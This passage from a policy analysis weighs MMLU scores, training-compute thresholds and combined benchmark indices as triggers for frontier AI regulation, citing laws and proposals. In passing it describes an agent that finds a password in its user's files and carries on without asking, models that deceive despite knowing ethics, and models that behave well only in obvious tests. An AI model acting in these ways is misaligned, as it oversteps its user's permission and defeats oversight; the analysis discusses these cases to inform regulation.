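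| Correlation | General score one standard deviation below average | General score one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 0.9 | below 0.01% | 41% |

With either correlation, a strong model might be dangerous, so the regulator has to test it. A weak model is very unlikely to be dangerous if the correlation is 0.9, and fairly unlikely if it is 0.6. The smallest figure in the table depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, which real models don't follow exactly. A 2.3% chance might be acceptable if the danger is phishing emails, but not if it is a pandemic.

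MMLU's other weaknesses also matter less when it is used to exempt low-scoring models. Saturation affects the top of the scale, but scores still differ widely at the bottom, where an exemption would apply. Differences of a few points between testers won't make a model that scores 85% look like one that scores 35%. A developer who wanted an exemption would also find it hard to hide a gap that large.

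### Models that an exam would miss

The calculation applies to general-purpose models, whose abilities tend to rise together. A developer can break that pattern by training a model on one subject, and the clearest examples are in biology.

Evo 1 and Evo 2 are genome language models, which learn to predict what comes next in genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) reports that 16 of the nearly 300 designs the researchers made and tested produced working viruses.

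AI models that generate viruses can't sensibly take MMLU, because they do not write English. A law that exempted models with a missing or very low score would therefore exempt them. According to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*, the researchers left viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of the training data as a precaution, but another developer might include them.

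People disagree about how much the models contributed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the work to tuning a model on thousands of poems, including 134 copies of one famous poem, and then praising it for writing something very similar. On this view, the viruses are variations on a known one, and the models are further from inventing a dangerous virus than the headlines suggested. eukaryote still thinks the researchers should stop. The disagreement is about biology, and an MMLU score has no bearing on it.

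Extra training on one subject can lower an ordinary language model's MMLU score, as it did for Code Llama. Such training could make a model more dangerous while lowering its score enough to exempt it from regulation. A regulator who exempts models with low general scores would therefore also need to check what data developers trained them on.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The biology and hacking tests above all measure capability, which is what a model can do. The EU's Code distinguishes this from propensity, which is what a model tends to do in a given situation. A capability test would give the same score to two agents that are equally good at breaking into computers, even if they behave differently when a routine repair requires a password they were not given. For example, one might stop and ask, while the other searches its user's files, finds the password and carries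 on.

Whether a model's abilities or its tendencies matter more depends on the risk. When a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the danger depends mainly on what the model can do and how easily the criminal can get round its refusals. To judge the risk that an agent will act against its user's wishes, the regulator needs to know both what the agent can do and what it tends to do.

MMLU scores are especially misleading about a model's propensity to behave harmfully. The benchmark has a subject on moral disputes, and Gemini labelled 808 questions in the MMLU collection as tests of misalignment. But a model can correctly explain why philosophers condemn deception and still deceive its user. Correct answers show that the model can identify what people consider wrong, which it would also need to do to hide misconduct.

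Some tests measure propensities rather than capabilities, including the MASK honesty benchmark in xAI's policy and the refusal tests in China's standard. A model that behaves well in one of these tests may behave differently elsewhere, whereas a model that solves a hard problem in a capability test has shown that it can solve it. Prandi and colleagues cite concerns that training can teach models to refuse harmful requests in obvious test scenarios while leaving worse tendencies that cleverer prompts can bring out.

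A low capability score can be useful because a model with little ability is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if it often lies or has other bad tendencies. It may still discriminate against job applicants or give people false medical advice, so it makes sense to exempt low-capability models only from duties meant to prevent large-scale harm.

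## Is training compute a better trigger than a test score?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a better first trigger than an MMLU score. A developer can estimate it before training starts and can't easily lower it without making the model weaker. But compute is a poor guide to what a finished model can do, and a worse one as training methods improve. Regulators can use it to decide which models need testing, but not as a substitute for the tests.

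### The thresholds in law

Most legislators who have written rules for the most advanced models have used compute to decide which models the rules cover. These were the main laws and bills in December 2026:

| Law or bill | Compute threshold (operations) | Money threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties from $500 million in revenue | In force |
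| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10^26 | Extra duties at two levels of revenue and spending | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | None | $100 million in training costs and $500 million in revenue | In committee |

Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the European and American compute thresholds have different legal effects. In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In the American laws, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model above that threshold still counts even if it performs poorly.

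The American compute threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, before any model on the market had crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had put the same threshold in SB 1047, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the governor had vetoed the bill. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but applied the financial test to the developer instead of the model. New York's law originally set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

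Congress has passed nothing comparable. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Unlike the state laws, it left out every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its sponsors later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and the rules for the most powerful models became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

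That bill has tiers, as CAIP's 2024 act did. Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the bill's clause on state laws was being rewritten and that the full new text was not yet public. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January.

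### Why compute suits a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is currently the best measure for finding models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a legal perspective in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They base their case on several properties of compute, most of which MMLU lacks.

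A developer can estimate compute before training by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they will run. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would keep about 10,000 chips busy for a year, and real training runs need more because chips seldom work at full speed. Developers have to plan a run of that size, so they would know its scale in advance. Using compute as the trigger therefore solves the timing problem in CAIP's 2023 draft.

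An approximate count of training compute is also enough. There is no standard method for measuring it, and two engineers may get somewhat different totals for the same run. But the compute in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a 10% error equals only about 25 days of growth. Disagreements about a model's MMLU score matter much more, because leading models score close together.

Outsiders can also check a training compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can confirm this without seeing the model or its training data. To check an MMLU score, an outsider needs access to the model and has to find a prompt that suits it.

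The biggest advantage of training compute is that it is harder to game than a test score. A company can keep a strong model below an MMLU threshold by testing it with a bad prompt. To stay below a compute threshold, it generally has to train less, which produces a weaker model, and that is roughly what the regulator wanted. There are ways around a compute threshold, but they take more work than choosing a bad prompt.

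Models that use more training compute also cost more to train, so a compute threshold exempts students and small companies. An MMLU threshold doesn't, since even small models can now score above 70%.

The comparison is closer when it comes to how well each measure tracks capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls regularly as developers add compute. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Compute is still a less direct measure of capability than a test score, and Heim and Koessler themselves call it "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and an even cruder one for risk. However, compute has no maximum, so it doesn't saturate as MMLU has, and it isn't tied to the subjects that one group of students collected.

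For these reasons, both groups of researchers want compute to start an investigation, not settle it. The developer of a model above the line would have to notify the regulator and run tests, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU's rule comes close to this design. However, a developer who wants to rebut the presumption again has a reason to show poor test results, so the regulator has to guard against weak elicitation at that stage.

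### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations today and that training becomes *k* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, the same capability takes 10^27 / *k*^*t* operations. This falls to 10^24 when *k*^*t* = 1,000, which gives

*t* = ln(1000) / ln(*k*).

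The same formula, with 10 or 100 in place of 1,000, shows when the capability drops to the American and European thresholds:

| Yearly efficiency gain (*k*) | Years until 10^26 is enough | Years until 10^25 is enough | Years until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The participant who raised this problem in the 2023 discussion of CAIP's draft assumed that *k* was 2. If it is 3, the ten years become about six. At any of these rates, a capability that now takes ten times the American threshold would fall below it within about three years. Test scores don't need to be corrected for better algorithms.

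A defender of compute can answer that the threshold still catches the first developer to reach a new capability. New capabilities tend to appear first in the largest models, and imitations that need less compute follow. In the table's middle row, a developer spending 10^27 operations reaches the capability about two years before anyone can do so unnoticed below the American threshold. A government could use those two years to test what the large model can do and prepare for the small ones. It gains nothing from the warning if it leaves the threshold where it is and does nothing else.

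### Smaller models and longer answers

Training becomes more efficient over years, but a developer can also get more from a given amount of compute right away, for example through distillation. A small model that learns from a large one may gain much of its ability, while the small model's own training run stays far below the threshold. A regulator could add the large model's compute to the total, but this is difficult when the two models belong to different companies.

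Further training after the main run causes a related problem. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as many operations as the main run. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Yet fine-tuning and other improvements at this stage could improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model that took 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one that took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold.

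Heim and Koessler would leave this later training out of the count, partly because other companies often do it and would have to measure again each time. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts it, and so does the FRONTIER Act. But including it may raise the total only slightly even when it improves the model a lot. Adding 14% to 10^25 operations gives 1.14 × 10^25, yet the model may perform like one trained with many times that amount.

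A more capable model can use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5, the stronger model.

Developers can also spend more computation when a model answers, which is called inference. The model may reason at greater length or try a problem many times. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then 45 attempts will produce at least one about 90% of the time:

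1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90.

The model's training compute is the same in both cases. This matters in a field such as hacking, where an attacker can easily see whether an attempt worked, but less so when checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's threshold and the 2023 US executive order placed no duties on inference. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the developer uses enough compute at inference. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, and it will vary by task. He concludes that training compute no longer determines capability among leading models, though he still considers it useful for initial screening.

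Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, are less worried because, when two models use the same amount of inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Both positions can be right. Training compute still helps to rank models under equal conditions, but a threshold requires a given amount of training compute to correspond to roughly the same level of capability, and it doesn't when models use different amounts of inference compute.

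### More models above the line

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. Grok 3 was the first to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She argues that lawmakers meant to cover a handful of systems but will impose audits and reports on many that pose no catastrophic risk.

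Two hundred models is still far fewer than the thousands that CAIP's first draft might have covered. Whether 200 is too many depends on what each developer has to do. A short report would be a modest burden, but a licence that takes 60 days to review would be a heavier one. Under California's law, the strictest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

The harder problem with a compute threshold is that it becomes less accurate in both directions over time. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed it, and as algorithms improve, more dangerous models fall below it. Moving the threshold to reduce one error makes the other worse. An MMLU threshold, by contrast, mainly comes to cover too many models.

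### Moving the line

The simplest way to keep a compute threshold up to date is to let someone change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law, and the AI Act mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are the best reason to lower the threshold. Reviews must take place at least every two years. If efficiency tripled each year, a capability that took 9 × 10^26 operations at one review would take 10^26 two years later, and the official could not lower the threshold to match.

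Heim and Koessler mention reasonable grounds for raising a threshold, including that models above it may prove harmless and that falling costs may subject companies to duties they can't afford. But the FRONTIER Act's bias, which is the opposite of the one in CAIP's 2024 act, is wrong for compute.

Legislators have some reason to fear an agency that can lower a threshold whenever it likes. Arnold and Bernardo propose limiting that power by stating the law's purpose, for example in a clause that allows updates to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. Regular review dates would let companies plan. Arnold and Bernardo note that the final version of SB 1047 had no such procedure, apart from an adjustment for inflation.

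### Adjusting for better algorithms

Another proposal is to regulate effective compute, which is the actual number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient training has become since some starting date. If efficiency has tripled every year for five years, a model trained with 10^24 operations counts as having used 243 × 10^24, or about 2.4 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

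Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Engineers can count chips and hours, but they can only estimate the efficiency multiplier by comparing old and new methods on some measure of performance. Effective compute therefore has some of the same problems as test scores, and a company could also argue that its own methods are not unusually efficient. In the example, if efficiency had doubled each year instead of tripling, the multiplier after five years would be 32, and the same model would count as 3.2 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold.

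A rough estimate of average progress might still help the official who sets the threshold, because it is good enough for deciding whether to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 operations. Companies would continue to count ordinary operations.

### Regulating the company instead

A trigger based on a company's revenue or spending avoids many disputes about how to count computing operations. Accountants already measure revenue and spending, and the trigger can cover everything the company builds, including small distilled models and systems that rely on heavy inference. Arnold and Bernardo still prefer compute, combined with other measures, because the special risks come from the models, and the companies that make them vary widely.

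Revenue is a weaker measure than spending, since a laboratory can build a powerful model long before it sells much. A hypothetical company that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold but qualify for the FRONTIER Act's second tier. If it had earned nothing, it would not qualify for that tier either, despite spending twice the required amount. It would still have to publish reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is a good reason to keep a compute threshold alongside the financial ones.

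The AI Kill Switch Act sets its thresholds only in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing, and that it applies to an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill does not cover structured testing or systems that a company keeps to itself. A threshold based on the number of computing operations used in training would at least have depended on how OpenAI trained the model, not on whether the model had customers.

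### What a compute count leaves out

Even with an exact count of training compute, a regulator wouldn't know what a model has learned. Two training runs of the same size could produce one model that is good at programming and another that is good at biology. A specialised model such as Evo 2 may matter because of its training data, but the EU and American thresholds apply to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler leave narrow models to other rules.

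Regulators also can't tell from training compute how a model tends to behave, whether its safeguards work, what tools a harness gives it or how many people rely on it. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users to measure reliance, though regulators can't know it before release. A draft AI law by Chinese scholars, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, lists scale of use beside compute and the number of parameters.

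In June 2026 the US Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the administration was worried about cyber capabilities, and that people disagreed about how serious the underlying vulnerability was. Officials could have used training compute to identify Fable 5 as a model that deserved attention months earlier, but to settle the disagreement they needed someone to test what it could do.

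## Would a combined score from many benchmarks do better?

A combined score is better than MMLU for telling whether a model is among the most advanced, because it doesn't depend on one exam and a regulator can replace the tests in it when they become too easy. It is not much better for telling whether a model is dangerous, since an average over many tests mostly measures general ability.

### What EU law asks for

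The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a combined score. Its extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition compares a model with others, an unchanged model could have high-impact capabilities one year and lack them the next.

If a model isn't caught by benchmarks or the compute threshold, the Commission can still add it to the class by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists criteria for that decision, including the amount of training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. One criterion mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so the Commission could consider abilities that an English-language exam would not reveal.

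A combined score could predict generality and capabilities well but systemic risk badly. Under Recital 111, benchmarks are meant to predict all three.

The Commission can add benchmarks through a delegated act, but it does not appear to have adopted any by December 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold either, although tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

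Some preparation is under way. The EU AI Act's scientific panel met in Brussels on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel's tasks include helping to develop benchmarks and advising on which models pose systemic risk. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the Commission's AI Office has also chosen a group of companies and a French national laboratory to build tests of hacking ability.

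### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

The most detailed plan for a combined score comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It does not represent the Commission's position. The method has six steps:

1. The regulator chooses a varied set of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, measure general abilities or add a skill that the others miss, and cost no more than about $1,000 and three days of one person's work. If companies are to test themselves, the questions must be public.
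2. It collects scores on all of them from many models, weak and strong.
3. It standardises each score by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores vary more.
4. It finds the first principal component of the standardised scores and uses it to weight the benchmarks.
5. It picks a reference model on the border of the "most advanced" group, and that model's combined score becomes the threshold.
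6. It reviews the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months.

The suggested set consists of MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, the hardest level of the competition mathematics test MATH, and parts of two agent tests. The agent tests are SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models, using only the four benchmarks that don't involve agents. With each benchmark score written as a number from 0 to 1, the result was

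score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

GPT-4o, their reference model, scored 0.99, and eight models scored higher. The component gave the four standardised scores almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each, so a plain average would rank the models similarly. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version of this average as a simpler option that loses little.

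The choice of reference model matters much more than the weights. If the regulator had picked o1-preview from the same list, only one other model, o3-mini, would have reached the threshold. The formula measures how far a model is from the reference, but Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the regulator to decide which models count as the most advanced. They say that GPT-4o was already out of date as a reference by July 2025.

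To save money, they would test models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would have no further duties under this test. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, where low scores would also end the process, and only the remaining models would take the expensive agent tests. A knowledge test is a sensible way to rule out weak models. In the trial, the first stage would have exempted 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 had outscored GPT-4o.

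### An example with three models

Suppose a regulator scores some invented models on three benchmarks: a science exam, a mathematics exam and an agent test in which the model fixes software bugs. A large table of past results gives these averages and standard deviations, and the first component weights the three benchmarks equally, at 0.577 each.

| | Science | Mathematics | Bug fixing | Combined score |
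|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past models | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| Spread | 10 | 20 | 15 | |
| Model A | 78% | 70% | 15% | 1.04 |
| Model B (reference) | 70% | 60% | 30% | 0.87 |
| Model C | 62% | 50% | 45% | 0.69 |

Model A is 1.8 spreads above average in science, 1.0 above in mathematics and 1.0 below in bug fixing, so its combined score is

0.577 × (1.8 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 1.04.

Model A is above the reference, so it gets the extra duties. Model C doesn't get them, although it fixes three times as many bugs. This result is defensible if the regulator wants to know which model is stronger overall, but if it fears what agents might do, it should have put the duties on Model C instead.

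### Missing and disputed scores

Companies don't always publish every score, and Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing values in their table from the others. Suppose nobody had tested model A in the example on bug fixing. With equal weights, this method assumes that a model is as far above average on the missing test as on the rest. It would put model A 1.4 spreads above average, or at 51% of bugs fixed instead of 15%, and raise its combined score to 2.42. Such estimates are acceptable for research, but a regulator should run the missing test before imposing duties on anyone.

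Wrong scores are a bigger problem than missing ones. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from bottom in the trial because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. It got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have been released at the first step of staged testing. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models, is listed at 73.3% in mathematics, slightly above o1-preview, and at 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, worse than guessing. Wrong scores also affect the averages, spreads and weights used for every other model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

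For disputes, they propose that the regulator publish exact testing instructions. If the regulator then uses the company's stated method and gets a substantially better result than the company did, the regulator's result counts. Letting the higher result count is right for a rule under which high scores bring duties. It doesn't help when the stated method is weak, because the regulator would repeat it and get the same low score. This matters most for agent tests, where the instructions leave more of the harness to the company.

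### Gaming and saturation

A developer can't easily keep a strong model below a combined-score threshold by making it fail one test. To get o1-mini below GPT-4o's combined score through GPQA Diamond alone, its developer would have had to cut its score by 47 points, from 60% to 13%. Random guessing yields 25%, so anyone would notice that the model was failing on purpose.

Staged testing removes much of this protection. A low MMLU-Pro score ends the process, so the same developer would need to lower that score by only nine points, from 74% to just under 65%. A regulator could keep most of the savings by doing its own retests of some models that scored below 65%, especially those just below it.

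Models near the threshold are also easy to misclassify. In the trial, Mistral Large fell 0.05 short of GPT-4o, a gap equivalent to about three questions on GPQA Diamond. On a test of 198 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 44% by about 3.5 points, or 0.12 on the combined scale. Both models answered the same questions, which cancels some of this variation, but hardly enough to make a gap of 0.05 meaningful.

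Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how stable the whole ranking was by leaving out each of the four benchmarks in turn. Of the 528 pairs of models, only 18 to 23 changed order. When they left out two benchmarks, 31 to 53 did. These results are reassuring, but the list runs from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and most pairs are so far apart that almost any set of tests would rank them the same way. They are weaker evidence about the close cases that a regulator would have to decide.

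A combined score can saturate too. A model with perfect marks on all four tests would score 4.90, and o3-mini had reached 3.11 by early 2025. The proposal therefore calls for replacing any benchmark on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. By that definition, MMLU might never have counted as saturated, because errors in its answer key keep even excellent models several points below 100%. To account for this, Hobbhahn and colleagues let the regulator assume a lower maximum for tests with faulty questions.

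Replacing a benchmark also changes the scale, so a score of 0.99 before an update doesn't mean the same thing as 0.99 after it. The regulator can retest the reference model and carry on, but it can't easily tell how much models have improved since the law took effect, and the meaning of a fixed threshold would change with each update.

### Scores that survive a change of tests

One solution is to rate the benchmark questions. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes this in a companion study on whether a model is general-purpose at all and so falls under this part of the Act.

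They test four broad abilities, or cognitive domains: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and forming abstractions, and reasoning with numbers and logic. A language model follows written rules to rate how much of each ability every question demands. Adding two numbers from a long table, for example, demands a lot of searching and little arithmetic. To measure an ability, testers exclude the questions that demand more of something else, then find the level of demand at which the model being tested succeeds half the time. New questions can replace old ones as long as the rating rules stay the same.

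Burden and colleagues would like each level to reflect how many people could solve its questions, with one person in 1,000 able to solve a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. They admit that nobody can check the higher levels directly, because finding one person who can solve a level 5 question would take about 100,000 people. Researchers would have to extrapolate those levels from easier questions.

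A regulator then has to combine the abilities. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, while the geometric mean does so less and the harmonic mean less still. A model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would get 4.0, 3.3 and 2.5 respectively. Real models turned out to be more even than that. GPT-4o got 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84, and the choice of mean rarely mattered for the 15 models they compared. These are the numbers that would count as general-purpose at three thresholds:

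| Threshold | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As with the choice of reference model, the choice of threshold largely determines which models qualify. Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 fits what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But by their own figures, GPT-4o would fall just short, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would qualify with a score of 4.13.

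The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, solves the problem of changing tests in a different way and is already in use. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks, and the models don't all need to have taken the same ones. Epoch gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores under the formula

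expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above its difficulty should score about 73%, and one 10 points below should score about 27%. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no test in common, but they can be compared through models from the years between, which took some of the older and some of the newer tests. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

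This scale has no maximum, so harder benchmarks can extend it upwards as the old ones saturate. That makes it much better than MMLU for tracking progress over several years. But it would be harder to write into law, because each new set of results changes the fit slightly, and a model's index value can change after release even though the model hasn't. A statute would have to name the edition that counts, so that a developer just below a threshold knows which value applies. The index also depends partly on published scores, which are produced with different prompts and harnesses.

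### What an average leaves out

These combined scores measure a model's ability as an agent only if they include agent tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend two such tests but left them out of their trial, so the formula above would have given an excellent agent and a poor one the same score if their exam results matched. Even when agent tests are included, averaging dilutes their results. Qin and colleagues found models that were almost level on MMLU but 30 points apart at fixing bugs. In a plain average of six benchmarks, that gap would contribute only five points.

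Using the first principal component can weaken it further. The component captures what the benchmarks have in common, and in the trial it accounted for 69% of the variance. If the skill of acting as an agent is partly separate from general ability, some of it will be in the other 31%, which the combined score discards. Adding more agent tests would help by making that skill a larger part of what the benchmarks share. But the regulator's choice of tests would then determine the answer, and the regulator should say so.

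Averages are even less suitable for finding a single dangerous ability. In all three means that Burden and colleagues tried, a weakness in one area lowers the total, which makes sense for judging whether a model is general-purpose. But being bad at law doesn't make a model that could help design a pathogen any safer, so for that risk the highest score matters, not the average. CAIP's 2024 act took this approach by setting its trigger at 80% on any one listed benchmark.

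Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to find models that match the most advanced ones, but state that its suitability for identifying systemic risk is outside their scope. Their score therefore fits Article 3(64) well but does not address the part of Recital 111 about predicting systemic risk.

### Comparing models with the best one

A combined score makes it practical to set the threshold relative to the best current model, as the EU's definition does. The auditing proposal mentioned earlier covers models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, and Bleys suggested setting the threshold at a percentage of the best model's performance.

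Setting the threshold at a percentage of the top score is the weaker option, because combined scores have no natural zero. In the Joint Research Centre trial, o3-mini scored 3.11, and no other model reached 90% of that, or 2.80. The regulator could drop the constant of −5.25 from the formula without changing any model's rank. o3-mini would then score 8.36, and three models would reach the 90% threshold of 7.52. A rule based on time avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores and the dates on which models reached them.

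A relative threshold has the big advantage of rising as models improve, without anyone having to amend the law. The number of models it covers stays manageable, and the heaviest duties go to developers whose models have abilities nobody has examined before.

It also makes a company's legal position depend on its competitors. If a rival releases a much better model, the company's model may suddenly drop out of the regulated group. If progress stalls, weaker developers catch up and the group grows, even though no model has become more capable than those already on the market. The regulator also has to know which model is best, and that model may be unreleased. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on developers' own criteria.

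The most serious weakness is that models stop being covered without becoming safer. Suppose the best model gains 15 points a year on an index, models can give real help with a biological weapon once they score 160, and the law covers any model that scores at least as high as the best model of a year earlier.

| Year | Best model | Lowest score covered | Dangerous models not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
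| 0 | 160 | 145 | None |
| 1 | 175 | 160 | None |
| 2 | 190 | 175 | 160 to 175 |
| 3 | 205 | 190 | 160 to 190 |

A model that scores 162 is covered by the rule in year 1 but not in year 2. By then more companies can build one, probably at lower cost, and some may release the weights for anyone to download. The rule therefore stops applying just as the ability spreads. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that some models will lose their high-impact status when the threshold rises, which follows from the Act's definition.

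There is a case for no longer restricting old models. If a stronger model is freely available, restricting a weaker one achieves little, which was Larsen's reason for placing CAIP's line just above Llama 2. Defences can also improve. Once software companies have used a new model to find and fix flaws in their programs, an older model's hacking ability may be much less useful to criminals. But this depends on someone making the repairs, and it doesn't hold for every danger, since a better language model doesn't make people immune to a virus.

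### Adding a fixed floor

A fixed floor would close the gap. The law would cover any model that is within a year of the best or scores above a set level, such as 160 in the example. In year 3, it would then still cover models between 160 and 190.

However, a fixed floor eventually has the same problem as any fixed line. In year 3 the combined rule covers every model scoring from 160 to 205, three times the range of the relative rule alone, and the range keeps growing. That would be hard to defend if every model above the floor needed the same audits as the newest ones, but the duties can differ. Models close to the best need broad testing because nobody yet knows what they can do. The danger from older models above the floor is already known, so the rule could require their developers only to keep the relevant safeguards in place and report serious incidents.

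A regulator also needs a way to release models from the floor when the danger has passed. The AI Act provides part of this in Recital 111, under which a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask the Commission to reassess whether the model still presents systemic risks. The reassessment concerns whether the risk remains, regardless of the model's rank. The developer could offer evidence, for example, that defences have caught up or that the model never had the feared ability.

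The floor needs a scale that keeps its meaning over time, which rules out a combined score that resets every six months. An index like Epoch's would be better, but a score of 160 would still be only a proxy for the ability to help with a weapon, and a specialised model could have that ability with a much lower score. If a good test of the dangerous ability exists, the regulator should set the floor on that test and use the combined score to decide which models must take it.

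## Are tests of agents ready to serve as legal triggers?

Tests of agents are not ready to be the sole basis for requiring a company to get a licence, because reasonable choices about how to run and score them can change a result several-fold. They are good enough to use as early warnings, where a high result leads only to a closer look.

### The harness

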